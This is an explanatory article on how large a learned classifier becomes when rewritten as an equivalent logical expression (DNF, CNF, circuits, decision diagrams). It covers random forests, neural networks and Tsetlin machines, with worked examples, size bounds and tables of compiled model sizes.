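# How large a learned classifier becomes when it is rewritten as logic

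## What it means to rewrite a classifier as logic

A classifier is a program that uses a description of a case to assign it to a class, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application, or "at risk" or "not at risk" for a patient. The classifiers that score best on tabular data, where each case is one row of a spreadsheet, learn from past examples. Random forests and boosted trees add up the votes or scores of many decision trees, and neural networks chain large numbers of weighted sums. Nobody can tell which combinations of facts lead to a refusal by reading hundreds of trees or thousands of weights.

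A logical expression built from AND, OR and NOT makes those combinations explicit. Software can also prove things about it, for instance that a refusal would stand whatever the applicant's age. Rewriting a classifier as logic means finding an equivalent expression, one that gives the same answer as the classifier on every possible input. Such an expression always exists if the input consists of finitely many yes/no facts, but it may be a few times the size of the model or millions of times, depending on the model and the form of logic.

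### Features, terms and circuits

Rewriting a classifier as logic starts with features, which are yes/no properties of the input. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) uses the example of a toy medical classifier whose inputs are a patient's age, blood type and weight. "Age is 55 or over" is already a feature. Blood type has four values, so it becomes several features, such as "blood type is A" and "blood type is B". A numeric measurement becomes a series of comparisons with fixed cut points. A two-class classifier over n features is then a function that accepts or rejects each of 2^n possible inputs. With more than two classes, each class gets its own logical expression, which is true of exactly the inputs in that class. Ji and Darwiche call these expressions class formulas. They depend only on the classifier's decisions, so a forest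 and a neural network that always agree have equivalent class formulas.

A literal is a feature or its negation, such as A or not A. A term is several literals joined by AND, such as "A and not C". A DNF (disjunctive normal form) is an OR of terms. It reads as a list of rules, and the classifier accepts an input if any one of them is satisfied. A CNF (conjunctive normal form) is an AND of groups, where each group is an OR of literals. It reads as a list of requirements that must all hold.

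DNF and CNF are both special cases of a formula, in which ANDs and ORs may nest to any depth but each intermediate result feeds into only one place. In a circuit, several later steps can use the same intermediate result, just as several spreadsheet cells can refer to the same cell. A negation normal form (NNF) circuit applies negation only to individual features. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) notes that any circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs can be converted to an NNF circuit at most twice as large.

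### Listing every accepted input

Any classifier over n yes/no features can be converted to logic by running it on all 2^n inputs and writing a term for each input it accepts. The term mentions every feature, negated wherever that input has a "no". It is true only of that input, so the OR of all the terms is true of exactly the accepted inputs. Jukna (2012), in *Our Adversary*, gives this construction and the corresponding one for CNF, in which each group of literals excludes one rejected input. Neither construction requires knowing how the classifier works internally.

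Shi and colleagues give the example of a single artificial neuron with three yes/no inputs, A, B and C, which is small enough to work by hand. The neuron adds 1.15 if A is yes, adds 0.95 if B is yes, subtracts 1.05 if C is yes, and fires when the total is at least 0.52.

| A | B | C | Weighted sum | Fires? | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | no | |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | yes | not A and B and not C |
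| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | no | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | yes | A and not B and not C |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | no | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | yes | A and B and not C |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | yes | A and B and C |

Four accepting rows with three literals each make a DNF of 12 literals. It shrinks easily. The last two terms differ only in C, so once A and B both hold the value of C is irrelevant, and the pair merges into "A and B". The row where A and B hold without C also pairs with each of the two other accepting rows, which yields "A and not C" and "B and not C". The result is

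(A and B) or (A and not C) or (B and not C)

with 6 literals. This is a majority vote: the neuron fires when at least two of A, B and not-C hold. The three weights differ in size, but the differences never change an answer, and the expression leaves them out.

No DNF for this neuron is shorter. The neuron fires when only A holds, when only B holds, and when all three features hold. Any two of these inputs agree on only one feature, so a term that accepts both can contain only that one literal, and it would also accept some input on which the neuron does not fire. The three inputs therefore need three separate terms. Each term needs at least two literals because no single literal guarantees firing, so the total is at least 6. A formula with deeper nesting can be slightly shorter. Shi and colleagues write the neuron as "not C and (A or B), or else C and A and B". The second C is redundant,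 and removing it leaves 5 literals.

Merging does not always help. The parity function accepts an input when an odd number of its features hold, so flipping any one feature changes the answer. Every term must therefore mention all n features and can accept only one input, and Jukna concludes that a DNF for parity needs 2^(n−1) terms. For 20 features, that is 524,288 terms and about 10.5 million literals. A circuit can instead compute the parity and its negation one feature at a time, using each result twice in the next step. This takes 111 ANDs and ORs for 20 features.

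The table soon becomes impossible to write down, even when the final expression is short. Thirty features give more than a billion rows. The black-and-white images that Shi and colleagues classify are 16 by 16 pixels, so they have 256 features, which give about 10^77 rows. Practical conversion procedures therefore work from the structure of the model. For a neural network, Shi and colleagues convert each neuron to a circuit separately, then connect the circuits in the same pattern as the network.

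### What counts as size

The 12, 6 and 5 above are counts of literals, the usual measure of size for formulas. Trees, diagrams and circuits are usually measured by their number of nodes. But authors define "size" differently. Jukna measures a DNF by its number of terms, which gives the shrunken neuron a size of 3. *Explainability via Short Formulas* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2022) counts every feature symbol, connective and negation, which gives it a size of 13.

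When a formula has negation only on features, it makes little difference whether we count literals or all symbols, because a formula with k literals contains k − 1 two-way ANDs and ORs and at most k negations. Counting terms can mislead more, since a list of ten rules may hold twenty literals or two thousand. Comparing a circuit's node count with a formula's literal count needs the most care. Unfolding a circuit into a formula duplicates each reused part everywhere it occurs, including inside other duplicated parts, so the formula can be much larger than the circuit.

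### Almost every function needs a huge circuit

Reusing intermediate results keeps the circuit for parity small, but most functions need large circuits even with reuse, as a counting argument shows. Claude Shannon introduced the argument in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949), and Rao (2024) gives a very short version in *Lower bounds for Circuits and Turing Machines*.

A function of n features can accept or reject each of the 2^n inputs independently, so there are 2^(2^n) functions, which is 256 for three features and over four billion for five. In a circuit with s nodes, each node is either a gate or reads a feature. A gate is an AND, an OR or a NOT, and each of its inputs comes from one of at most s places, so there are at most 3s² possibilities for a gate. There are n possibilities for a node that reads a feature. This gives at most (4s²)^s circuits, which is less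 than 2^(3s log s), with logarithms to base 2. If s is 2^n/(3n), that bound is below 2^(2^n), so there are fewer circuits than functions, and some function has no circuit of that size.

For a slightly smaller circuit size s, nearly all functions, rather than just some, need circuits larger than s. Rao shows that at most 1 in 2^(2^(n−2)) functions of n features has a circuit of size 2^n/(4n). With 20 features, at most one function in 2^262,144 has a circuit of about 13,100 nodes.

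The bound is also nearly tight. Xu (2021), in *Separating Circuits*, proves it alongside Oleg Lupanov's matching 1958 result that every function of n features has a circuit of roughly 2^n/n gates. Lupanov's construction lays out the truth table as a grid, cuts the grid into strips, and computes each column pattern only once per strip, even if it recurs there. Formulas cannot reuse results this way, and Jukna gives their corresponding size as about 2^n/log n.

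All this concerns functions picked at random, so it may not apply to a trained model, whose function is not random. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) recasts the argument as one about data compression. A truth table is a string of 2^n bits, and writing down a circuit with s gates takes about s log s bits. A typical function needs about 2^n/n gates, and describing a circuit of that size takes nearly 2^n bits, so the circuit saves almost nothing over the table.

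Unlike most functions, a learned function has a short description, which is its model file. A single neuron with 256 inputs has 256 weights and a threshold. At 32 bits per number, that is 8,224 bits, so such neurons can compute at most 2^8,224 of the 2^(2^256) Boolean functions of 256 inputs. A statement can therefore be true of almost all functions and still be false for every function these neurons compute.

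Xu notes that any computation that runs in polynomial time can be unrolled into a circuit of polynomial size. A model that computes its answer with a modest number of additions and comparisons therefore has a circuit of modest size, however large 2^n is. If a conversion produces something exponentially larger than the model, the cause is the form of logic or the conversion procedure.

With present methods, it is hardly possible to prove that a particular trained model needs a large circuit. The strongest lower bound that Yianni and Allahyar cite in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) for any explicitly defined, efficiently computable function is about 4n gates, where n is the number of input bits and a gate may be any operation on two bits. For 20 features that is 80 gates, while almost every function of 20 features requires tens of thousands. *Constructive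 Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) notes that nobody has found a function that provably needs 10n gates even in the wider class NP, where accepted inputs have short, quickly checkable proofs.

### Three sizes that are easy to confuse

"The forest is a thousand times larger as logic" could be a comparison between any two of three sizes: the size of the model, the size of the expression that a conversion procedure produced, and the size of the smallest equivalent expression in a given form. For the neuron, the model is four numbers, the truth-table procedure outputs 12 literals, and the smallest DNF has 6.

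On real models, the numbers can differ greatly. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, trained random forests on public datasets and converted each one into an NNF circuit with their own method and into a decision diagram with an earlier method. A decision diagram is a decision tree in which identical subtrees are merged. Four of their forests show the range.

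| Dataset | Nodes in the forest | Nodes in the circuit | Nodes in the decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| mofn-3-7-10 | 2,904 | 4,100 | 15 |
| iris | 1,084 | 25,125 | 1,802 |
| ring | 615 | 641 | 190,706 |
| phoneme | 2,870 | 6,199 | 1,410,646 |

The phoneme forest roughly doubles in size when rewritten as a circuit, to 6,199 nodes, and grows almost 500-fold when rewritten as a diagram, to 1.4 million. Both compute the same decisions, so the diagram's size doesn't mean that the forest learned something very complicated. The 1.4 million figure also comes from one run of one procedure, and testing the features in a different order can change a diagram's size a great deal.

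With mofn-3-7-10, a dataset with ten yes/no features, the circuit's size would instead overstate what the forest of 100 trees had learned. The circuit has 4,100 nodes, but a diagram with 15 nodes computes the same function, and a diagram converts directly into a circuit. Shi and colleagues point out that a diagram node testing x is equivalent to "(x and the yes-branch) or (not x and the no-branch)", which is two ANDs and an OR. So this forest has a circuit of at most 45 gates plus at most 20 literals. The circuit that the procedure built is more than 60 times larger than necessary because the procedure follows the forest's structure and keeps most of its redundancy.

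The size of the formula a method outputs is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest equivalent formula. Jaakkola and colleagues define a global explanation as an equivalent formula of minimal size, and they call the task of finding one the general explanation problem. This task is hard to compute, so published figures for large models are nearly always output sizes.

For flat forms, unlike circuits, there are proven lower limits on size that hold for any conversion procedure. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) proves that any DNF or CNF converts into an equivalent random forest in linear time, but that no translation from forests to DNF or CNF keeps the size polynomial. Some forests therefore have no DNF of reasonable length. The theorem concerns the worst case, and a particular trained forest may be far from it, as the 15-node diagram shows.

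## Choosing the features and the logical form

Before a classifier is converted to logic, someone has to choose which yes/no features will represent the numbers in the data and which logical form the result will take. The features limit how large the expression can get. The form determines how close a particular model comes to that limit, and which questions software can answer about the result in reasonable time.

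### Turning numbers into features

For tree-based models, training already determines the features. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) describes how the learning algorithm creates a threshold test for a numeric input, such as "x is at most 3", and a membership test for a categorical one, such as "blood type is A or B". Each distinct test becomes one feature. The conversion loses nothing, because the model uses a numeric input only through these tests.

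Choi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests*, give a small tree that compares X with 2 and 6, and Y with −7. X therefore falls into one of three intervals and Y into one of two, so the infinitely many inputs collapse into six groups. The tree accepts if X is at least 2 but below 6, or if X is below 2 and Y is at least −7. With threshold features this becomes

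(X < 6 and not X < 2) or (X < 2 and not Y < −7)

which has 4 literals. A shorter version with 3 literals is

X < 6 and (not X < 2 or not Y < −7)

The two expressions give different results when "X < 2" is true, "X < 6" is false and Y is at least −7. No number is less than 2 but not less than 6, so both expressions are equivalent to the tree.

Thresholds on the same input are nested in this way in any model. Two thresholds allow three of the four yes/no combinations. In general, p thresholds cut the number line into p + 1 intervals, so only p + 1 of the 2^p combinations can occur.

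Forests can contain many thresholds. In *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees*, Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen (2025) count 957 distinct tests in a 100-tree forest for phoneme, a dataset with five numeric inputs. Their 100-tree forest for mofn-3-7-10 has only 10 distinct tests, because its ten inputs are all yes/no, although both forests have roughly 1,400 decision nodes.

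The number of intervals limits how complicated the forest's behaviour can be. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, define a cell as a combination of intervals, one for each input. A tree ensemble gives the same answer everywhere inside a cell, and the number of cells is the product of (thresholds + 1) over all the inputs. If the 957 phoneme tests divide evenly among the five inputs, each input has about 192 intervals, which gives 192^5 or about 2.6 × 10^11 cells. Any other split would give fewer cells, so this is an upper limit. The same calculation for four of the forests gives the following.

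| Dataset | Inputs | Distinct tests | Yes/no combinations | Cells, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mofn-3-7-10 | 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| iris | 4 | 94 | 2 × 10^28 | 360,000 |
| phoneme | 5 | 957 | 10^288 | 2.6 × 10^11 |
| magic | 10 | 349 | 10^105 | 3.6 × 10^15 |

The magic forest has far fewer tests than the phoneme forest but a higher ceiling, because it has twice as many inputs.

A DNF needs at most one term for each accepted cell, and each term needs at most two literals per numeric input, one for each end of the interval. The phoneme forest therefore has a DNF of at most 2.6 × 10^11 terms and 2.6 × 10^12 literals. A decision tree can locate the cell by binary search. With 192 intervals per input, this takes at most 8 tests for each of the five inputs, so no path needs more than 40 tests, even if the tree has billions of leaves.

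The decision diagram for phoneme has 1.4 million nodes, far below this ceiling. But the user can lower the ceiling by limiting the number of cut points. With only ten permitted per input, a forest on five inputs has at most 11^5 = 161,051 cells, however many trees it contains. Limiting the cut points may reduce accuracy.

### Ruling out impossible combinations

Logic software treats features as independent unless it also receives rules that connect them. Without such rules, a count of accepted inputs for the phoneme forest could include impossible ones, such as an input with a value below 3 but not below 5. The rules for thresholds state that a value below one threshold is also below the next higher one. An input with p thresholds needs p − 1 of these rules, so the phoneme forest, with 957 thresholds on five inputs, needs 957 − 5 = 952, each an OR of two literals. For categorical inputs,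 *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, 2020) uses one feature per value and requires exactly one to be true. For the four blood types, six rules each forbid a pair of values, and a seventh requires at least one.

Intervals can also be used directly as features. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) collects all the thresholds on an input and creates one feature for each of the intervals they define. "X is between 3 and 5" may be a single literal, but "X is below 5" becomes an OR of every interval below 5, which is long if there are 192 of them.

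The choice of features also affects which explanations software can extract. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of an input's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. Choi and colleagues consider an input with four intervals and a classifier that accepts the first and the third. No single term covers both intervals with threshold features, but "not interval 2 and not interval 4" does with interval features. They found that only interval features, negated in this way, let them translate each Boolean reason separately into a correct statement about the original input. The same classifier can thus have different literal counts under different features, so two published sizes are comparable only if they use the same features.

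Some models need their inputs converted to yes/no features before training. One is the Tsetlin machine, which learns terms that vote for or against a class. *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines* (2020) uses cut points at each whole number from 1 to 10, so 5.5 becomes five yeses followed by five noes. It recommends a finer grid where the data are dense.

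Neural networks and linear models, too, can be converted exactly only if the cut points are chosen before training. A model trained on raw numbers might accept whenever x + y exceeds 1. Its boundary is a slanted line, which no finite set of thresholds on x and y separately can reproduce, so cut points added after training give only an approximation.

### What each form makes easy

Even with the features fixed, the same function can be written in many logical forms. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares forms by how compact they are and which questions are easy to answer from them. A question is easy if an algorithm can answer it in time polynomial in the size of the expression. It is hard if no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

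The comparison includes two kinds of restricted circuit. In a decomposable circuit (DNNF), the parts joined by an AND never share a feature. A decomposable circuit is also deterministic if the alternatives joined by an OR can never hold at the same time. The table gives results for both kinds on four questions, and its row for decision trees comes from *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021).

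| Form | Does it accept any input? | Does a given term guarantee acceptance? | How many inputs does it accept? | Are two expressions equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNF | easy | hard | hard | hard |
| CNF | hard | easy | hard | hard |
| Decision tree | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| Ordered decision diagram | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| Decomposable circuit | easy | hard | hard | hard |
| Deterministic decomposable circuit | easy | easy | easy | unknown |
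| Unrestricted circuit | hard | hard | hard | hard |

"Would this refusal stand whatever the applicant's age?" is an example of the second question. The term lists all the applicant's features except age, and the expression is the one for refusals. Perhaps surprisingly, this is hard to check in a DNF, even though a DNF is easy to read. Several rules can guarantee a decision together when none of them does alone. For example, A guarantees "(A and B) or (A and not B)", but neither term follows from A. The number of ways rules can jointly cover the remaining cases grows very quickly with the number of rules. The check is simple in a CNF because every group must hold, so each can be checked separately. But finding an accepted input is hard, since a feature value that satisfies one group can break another.

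Decomposability removes that conflict. If the two sides of an AND share no features, software can satisfy each side on its own and combine the results. Determinism makes counting possible, because no input falls under two alternatives. The three-input neuron from the previous section shows how this works. It can be written as

(not C and (A or (not A and B))) or (C and A and B)

Of the four combinations of A and B, "A" accepts two and "not A and B" accepts one, so the inner OR accepts 3. The AND with "not C" leaves 3 × 1 = 3. The other alternative, with C, accepts 1. The total is 4, which matches the four accepting rows of the truth table.

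Ordered decision diagrams also make it easy to check whether two classifiers are equivalent. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) restates that, for a fixed order of the features, every function has exactly one fully merged diagram, so equivalent classifiers produce identical diagrams. *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2024) still lists as open whether equivalence is easy to check for deterministic decomposable circuits. Darwiche and Marquis mention a fast randomized test, which may be enough in practice.

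### What the restrictions cost in size

Darwiche and Marquis call one form at least as succinct as another if it can express everything the other can with at most a polynomial increase in size. Unrestricted circuits are the most succinct by this measure, followed by decomposable circuits, deterministic decomposable circuits, and ordered decision diagrams. At each step down this order, the representations of some functions grow by more than any polynomial. Some of the original proofs relied on unproven assumptions. *A Compilation of Succinctness Results for Arithmetic Circuits* (2021) reports that later work removed the assumption for the step from decomposable to deterministic decomposable circuits. It also cites a family of short CNFs, with just two features per clause and no negation, whose decomposable circuits are all exponentially large.

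DNF is less succinct than the decomposable circuit and makes none of the questions that Darwiche and Marquis study any easier to answer. Parity of 20 features needs 524,288 terms in DNF but only 39 decision nodes in an ordered diagram, because each level only has to record whether the count so far is odd or even. The argument for DNF is that people can read it. Darwiche and Marquis treat that as a separate purpose, since a form for software to query need not be one that people can write or interpret. They advise listing the questions first and then choosing the most succinct form that makes all of them easy to answer.

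Following this advice can mean converting twice. The circuits that Ji and Darwiche build from random forests stay so close to the size of the forest because they are unrestricted. To compute explanations, Ji and Darwiche then convert these circuits into a more restricted form, a kind of decision diagram without a fixed order. They have no useful bound on how long this second conversion takes.

The other common choice is a CNF with auxiliary variables, which represent intermediate results such as "tree 7 votes yes". It stays short, and a SAT solver, which searches for an input that satisfies a CNF, can often still answer the hard questions. But the CNF is not an equivalent expression in the features alone. Ji and Darwiche point out that it can be false for an input that the forest accepts if the auxiliary variables have the wrong values.

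### Which models translate into which

How large the result of a conversion becomes also depends on the type of the original model. De Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, settle this for every pair among eleven types of classifier and logical expression. A polynomial-size translation from type A to type B exists if there is a fixed polynomial p such that every classifier of type A with size s has an equivalent of type B with size at most p(s). A polynomial-time translation also requires an efficient algorithm for producing that equivalent.

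Translation between the learned models adds little to a model's size in one direction, from decision trees to random forests, from forests to boosted trees, and from boosted trees to neural networks whose neurons output yes or no. A tree is a forest of one, and a forest is a set of boosted trees with equal weights. Turning boosted trees into a network starts with rewriting each tree as ANDs and ORs. With yes as 1 and no as 0, a neuron can compute "a and b" by checking whether a + b is at least 2, and "a or b" by checking whether it is at least 1. A final neuron then adds up the weighted votes.

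Some differences between models do not matter. AdaBoost gives each tree one weight, while XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost put a score on each leaf. A tree with scores on its leaves can be split into one tree per distinct score in at most quadratic time. Similarly, a network with arbitrary weights can be converted in polynomial time to one that uses only +1 and −1, although de Colnet and Marquis warn that their procedure may be impractical.

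In the opposite direction, each step can cost an exponential increase. The proofs each use a specially chosen function.

The majority function, which accepts an input when at least half of its features are yes, is small as a forest but very large as a single decision tree. For 100 features, a forest of 100 trees that each test one feature computes it with 300 nodes. In a single tree, a path can end in "accept" only after it has found at least 50 yeses, since the untested features might all be noes. Each accepting leaf therefore covers at most 2^50 inputs. Majority accepts at least half of all 2^100 inputs, so the tree needs at least 2^49 accepting leaves, or about 5.6 × 10^14. The earlier result that some forests have no DNF or CNF of reasonable length also uses majority.

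**Converting boosted trees to a random forest** is difficult when the weights are large. A tree with weight 5 can become five identical trees with one vote each, but a b-bit weight may require about 2^b copies. To show that no other method avoids this growth, de Colnet and Marquis use a function that Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov introduced in 1992. The function has 4n² + 2n features, where n is a parameter. It treats each feature as +1 or −1, multiplies pairs of them, adds the products with weights of up to 2^n, and decides by the sign of the total. A seven-node tree can compute each product, so boosted trees can represent the function with a total size on the order of n². A small forest would yield a small two-layer network with small weights, but the 1992 result shows that any two-layer network with small weights must be large to compute this function. Every random forest for the function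 therefore has size at least on the order of 2^(n/2)/n^(5/2).

That bound is large only when the function has many features. Leaving aside the constant factor, it is below 1 for n = 20, where the function has 1,640 features, and about 11 billion for n = 100, where the function has 40,200. The result also depends on weights of unlimited precision. With a fixed number of bits per weight, copying increases the size by at most a constant factor, so the gap is no longer exponential, though for 32-bit weights that factor can be in the billions.

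**Converting a network to boosted trees** can make it much larger, as the parity function shows. Parity is 1 when an odd number of the n features hold and 0 otherwise. A two-layer network computes it with n + 1 neurons. In the first layer, neuron k fires if at least k features hold. The output neuron adds the first result, subtracts the second, adds the third, and so on. Boosted trees are weighted sums of terms, with one term for each path to a leaf. Goldmann proved in 1997 that a threshold on such a sum needs at least (1/4)(4/3)^(n/2) terms to compute parity once n is large enough. At n = 100 the formula gives about 440,000 terms, compared with 101 neurons for the network.

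The logical forms do not fit neatly into this sequence. Parity has a small ordered diagram and therefore a small decomposable circuit, so these two forms can be exponentially more compact than boosted trees. But some small forests have only exponentially large decomposable circuits, because the same is true of some short CNFs and any CNF converts into a forest of similar size. For a CNF with k groups, Audemard and colleagues build one tree per group and add k − 1 trees that always vote no, so a majority of the 2k − 1 trees votes yes only when all k groups hold. DNFs, decision trees and ordered diagrams all convert into decomposable circuits with little increase in size, so none of them can represent these forests compactly either.

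Like the earlier theorem on forests and DNF, all of these separations concern worst cases.

### Nine questions about a classifier

The map compares sizes, whereas Audemard and colleagues compare how easily nine explanation and verification questions can be answered for seven families of classifier. They illustrate the questions with a classifier that recognizes the common hollyhock from four features. It accepts a plant that has deciduous foliage and either heart-shaped leaves or both large flowers and a light green stem. For questions about a single plant, the answers below are for one with all four features.

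| Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Which of the plant's features, with the rest absent, are the fewest that keep the decision? | Deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves |
| What is one sufficient reason for the decision? | Deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves |
| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Removing deciduous foliage |
| How many inputs are in a class? | 11 of 16 are rejected |
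| Which inputs are in a class? | Rejected plants include one with every feature but deciduous foliage |
| Is a feature mandatory for a class? | Deciduous foliage is, for acceptance |
| Is a feature irrelevant to a class? | None is |
| Can gaining a feature ever turn acceptance into rejection? | No |
| How far from this plant is the most distant member of its class? | Two features |

All nine questions can be answered efficiently for decision trees, but each is NP-hard for the other six families (DNFs, decision lists, random forests, boosted trees, multilayer perceptrons and binarized neural networks). The proof starts from a standard hard problem, deciding whether a CNF accepts any input. Counting the accepted inputs would settle this immediately, and Audemard and colleagues find a similar link for each of the other questions. They then turn the CNF into each kind of model. For random forests,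 they use the trick with k − 1 trees that always vote no.

DNF fails even at listing the members of a class, because the questions apply to both classes. Finding an input that a DNF accepts is easy, but the inputs it rejects are exactly those that a CNF of the same size accepts, and finding one of those is hard in general.

The contrast between decision trees and everything else matters less when the classifier to explain is a forest. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and according to Ji and Darwiche, the methods that handle the most trees in practice use SAT solvers to answer the questions. A decision tree allows them to be answered in time polynomial in its size, but that size may be exponential in the size of the forest. Converting the 300-node majority forest to make these questions easy produces a tree with more than 5.6 × 10^14 leaves.

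## Converting a vote over clauses

The Tsetlin machine, which Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced in 2018, shows clearly how a vote lengthens a logical expression, because everything in it except the vote is already logic. Each term it learns, called a voting clause, casts one vote for or against a class. The clauses need no conversion, but turning the vote into a flat list of rules can take millions of terms, even with only 20 clauses.

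### How a Tsetlin machine decides

A machine with n features has 2n literals, and each clause may include any of them. As *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* (2026) describes, every literal in every clause has its own Tsetlin automaton, a small finite-state machine that rewards and penalties push towards "include" or "exclude" during training. Once training ends, only the included literals affect a clause's output.

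Half of the m clauses vote for the class and half vote against it. A clause casts its vote when all its literals hold. The machine subtracts the votes against from the votes for, and accepts the input if the result is zero or more. Some clauses may end up with no literals, and according to *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026), such a clause counts as true during training and false afterwards, so the conversion can ignore it.

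*Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines* (Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy machine that classifies film reviews as positive or not. Each feature records whether the review contains a certain word.

| Vote | Clause |
|---|---|
| For | truly and not depressive and not long and not worst |
| For | not boring and not worst and not long and not pretentious |
| Against | not excellent and not good and not like |
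| Against | not friendly and not charming and not fascinating |

A review that contains "truly", "friendly" and "charming" but none of the other words satisfies both supporting clauses and the first opposing clause, so it passes by two votes to one.

A review with "excellent", "friendly" and "long" satisfies no clause, so the vote is tied at zero and the rule above accepts it. Przybysz and colleagues instead define a tie as a rejection, yet the output variable of their logical encoding is true on a tie. The encoding is equivalent to a trained machine only if both treat ties the same way, so anyone who reuses it should check which rule the machine follows.

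A clause that includes both a feature and its negation can never vote, so a useful clause over n features has at most n literals, and a machine with m such clauses has at most m × n. Real machines can stay well below that limit. One that Przybysz and colleagues trained on IMDB film reviews has 1,000 clauses over 5,000 features. Its clauses average 175 literals, or about 175,000 in total, out of a possible 5 million.

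### The DNF of a simple majority

A vote is easiest to analyse when every clause counts in favour. Suppose there are m clauses with k literals each, no two clauses share a feature, and the model accepts when more than half of the clauses hold, which means at least t = floor(m/2) + 1 of them.

A DNF cannot count votes, so it needs a separate term for every set of t clauses. Each term joins all the literals in its t clauses with AND. There are C(m, t) ways to choose t clauses from m, so the DNF has C(m, t) terms, each with tk literals, where k is the number of literals per clause. For k = 2, the sizes are as follows.

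| Clauses | Literals in the clauses | Terms in the DNF | Literals per term | Literals in the DNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| 11 | 22 | 462 | 12 | 5,544 |
| 21 | 42 | 352,716 | 22 | 7.8 million |
| 101 | 202 | 2 × 10^29 | 102 | 2 × 10^31 |

Two more clauses multiply the number of terms by almost four. Longer clauses lengthen the terms but do not add any.

No shorter DNF exists. We can assume that the clauses contain no negations, since renaming a negated literal changes none of the counts. For each set of t clauses, take the input where all their features are yes and all other features are no. Exactly t clauses hold, so the DNF must accept this input. Suppose one term accepted the inputs for two different sets. It could mention only features on which the two inputs agree, so it would also accept the input where only the features in the clauses common to both sets are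 yes. Fewer than t clauses hold there, so the model rejects that input and the term is wrong. Each set of t clauses therefore needs its own term, so the DNF has at least C(m, t) terms.

The terms cannot be shorter either. If the term for some set left out one of the set's tk features, changing that feature from yes to no would make one clause fail, so only t − 1 clauses would still hold. The model would then reject the input, but the term would still accept it.

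The CNF is even larger for this model. It requires at least one clause to hold in every set of m − t + 1 clauses. For five clauses with two literals each, one such requirement is "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)", which multiplies out into 2^3 = 8 groups of three literals. The ten requirements make 80 groups. With 21 clauses, the CNF has 352,716 × 2^11 groups, or about 722 million.

### What votes against add

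An actual Tsetlin machine also has negative clauses, which vote against. Suppose one has five positive and five negative clauses, each with three literals, and no two clauses share a feature. It accepts when at least as many positive clauses hold as negative ones. Equivalently, the number of positive clauses that hold plus the number of negative clauses that fail must be at least 5 out of 10.

Negating a clause turns its AND into an OR. "A and B and C" fails if any of A, B or C is no, so a term can record the failure with any one of three literals. A term that relies on the failure of r clauses that vote against also needs 5 − r clauses that vote for. There are C(5, r) ways to choose each of these two groups, and 3^r ways for the r clauses to fail.

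| Failing clauses against (r) | Choices of clauses | Ways to fail | Terms | Literals per term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| 1 | 25 | 3 | 75 | 13 |
| 2 | 100 | 9 | 900 | 11 |
| 3 | 100 | 27 | 2,700 | 9 |
| 4 | 25 | 81 | 2,025 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 243 | 243 | 5 |

The DNF has 5,944 terms and 50,580 literals in total, for a machine with 30 literals. It is also the shortest DNF. The earlier proof also applies here, because changing any one feature can help acceptance in only one direction.

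Clause length now affects the number of terms. If each of the ten clauses has ten literals instead of three, the DNF needs 460,251 terms. With three literals per clause but ten clauses for and ten against, it needs 98 million terms, although the machine has only 60 literals.

The film-review machine is small enough to write out in full. If ties count as acceptance, its DNF has 22 terms and 84 literals, compared with 14 literals in the four clauses. The shortest terms have two literals, such as "excellent and friendly". When a review contains both words, neither of the two clauses that vote against can match, so the vote total cannot be negative. This rule is correct for the machine, but it is not one of the clauses.

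Some Tsetlin machines give clauses different weights. Abeyrathna, Granmo and Goodwin (2020), in *Extending the Tsetlin Machine with Integer-Weighted Clauses for Increased Interpretability*, found that whole-number weights cut the number of literals in the model by a factor of 6.5 on average over five datasets. As with weighted trees, each clause can be replaced by as many copies as its weight, so the vote works as before. Unequal weights can also shorten the DNF. A majority of seven separate clauses needs C(7, 4) = 35 terms. If one clause has three of the seven votes and four others have one each, the DNF needs only 5 terms, four that pair the heavy clause with a light one and one that joins all the light ones.

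### The ceiling set by the features

The number of features limits the number of terms, however many clauses vote. The 2^n inputs form pairs that differ only in the last feature. If the model accepts both inputs of a pair, one term without the last feature covers them. If it accepts only one, a term with all n features covers that input. Each pair therefore needs at most one term, so no DNF over n features needs more than 2^(n−1) terms. With 20 features, the limit is 524,288 terms.

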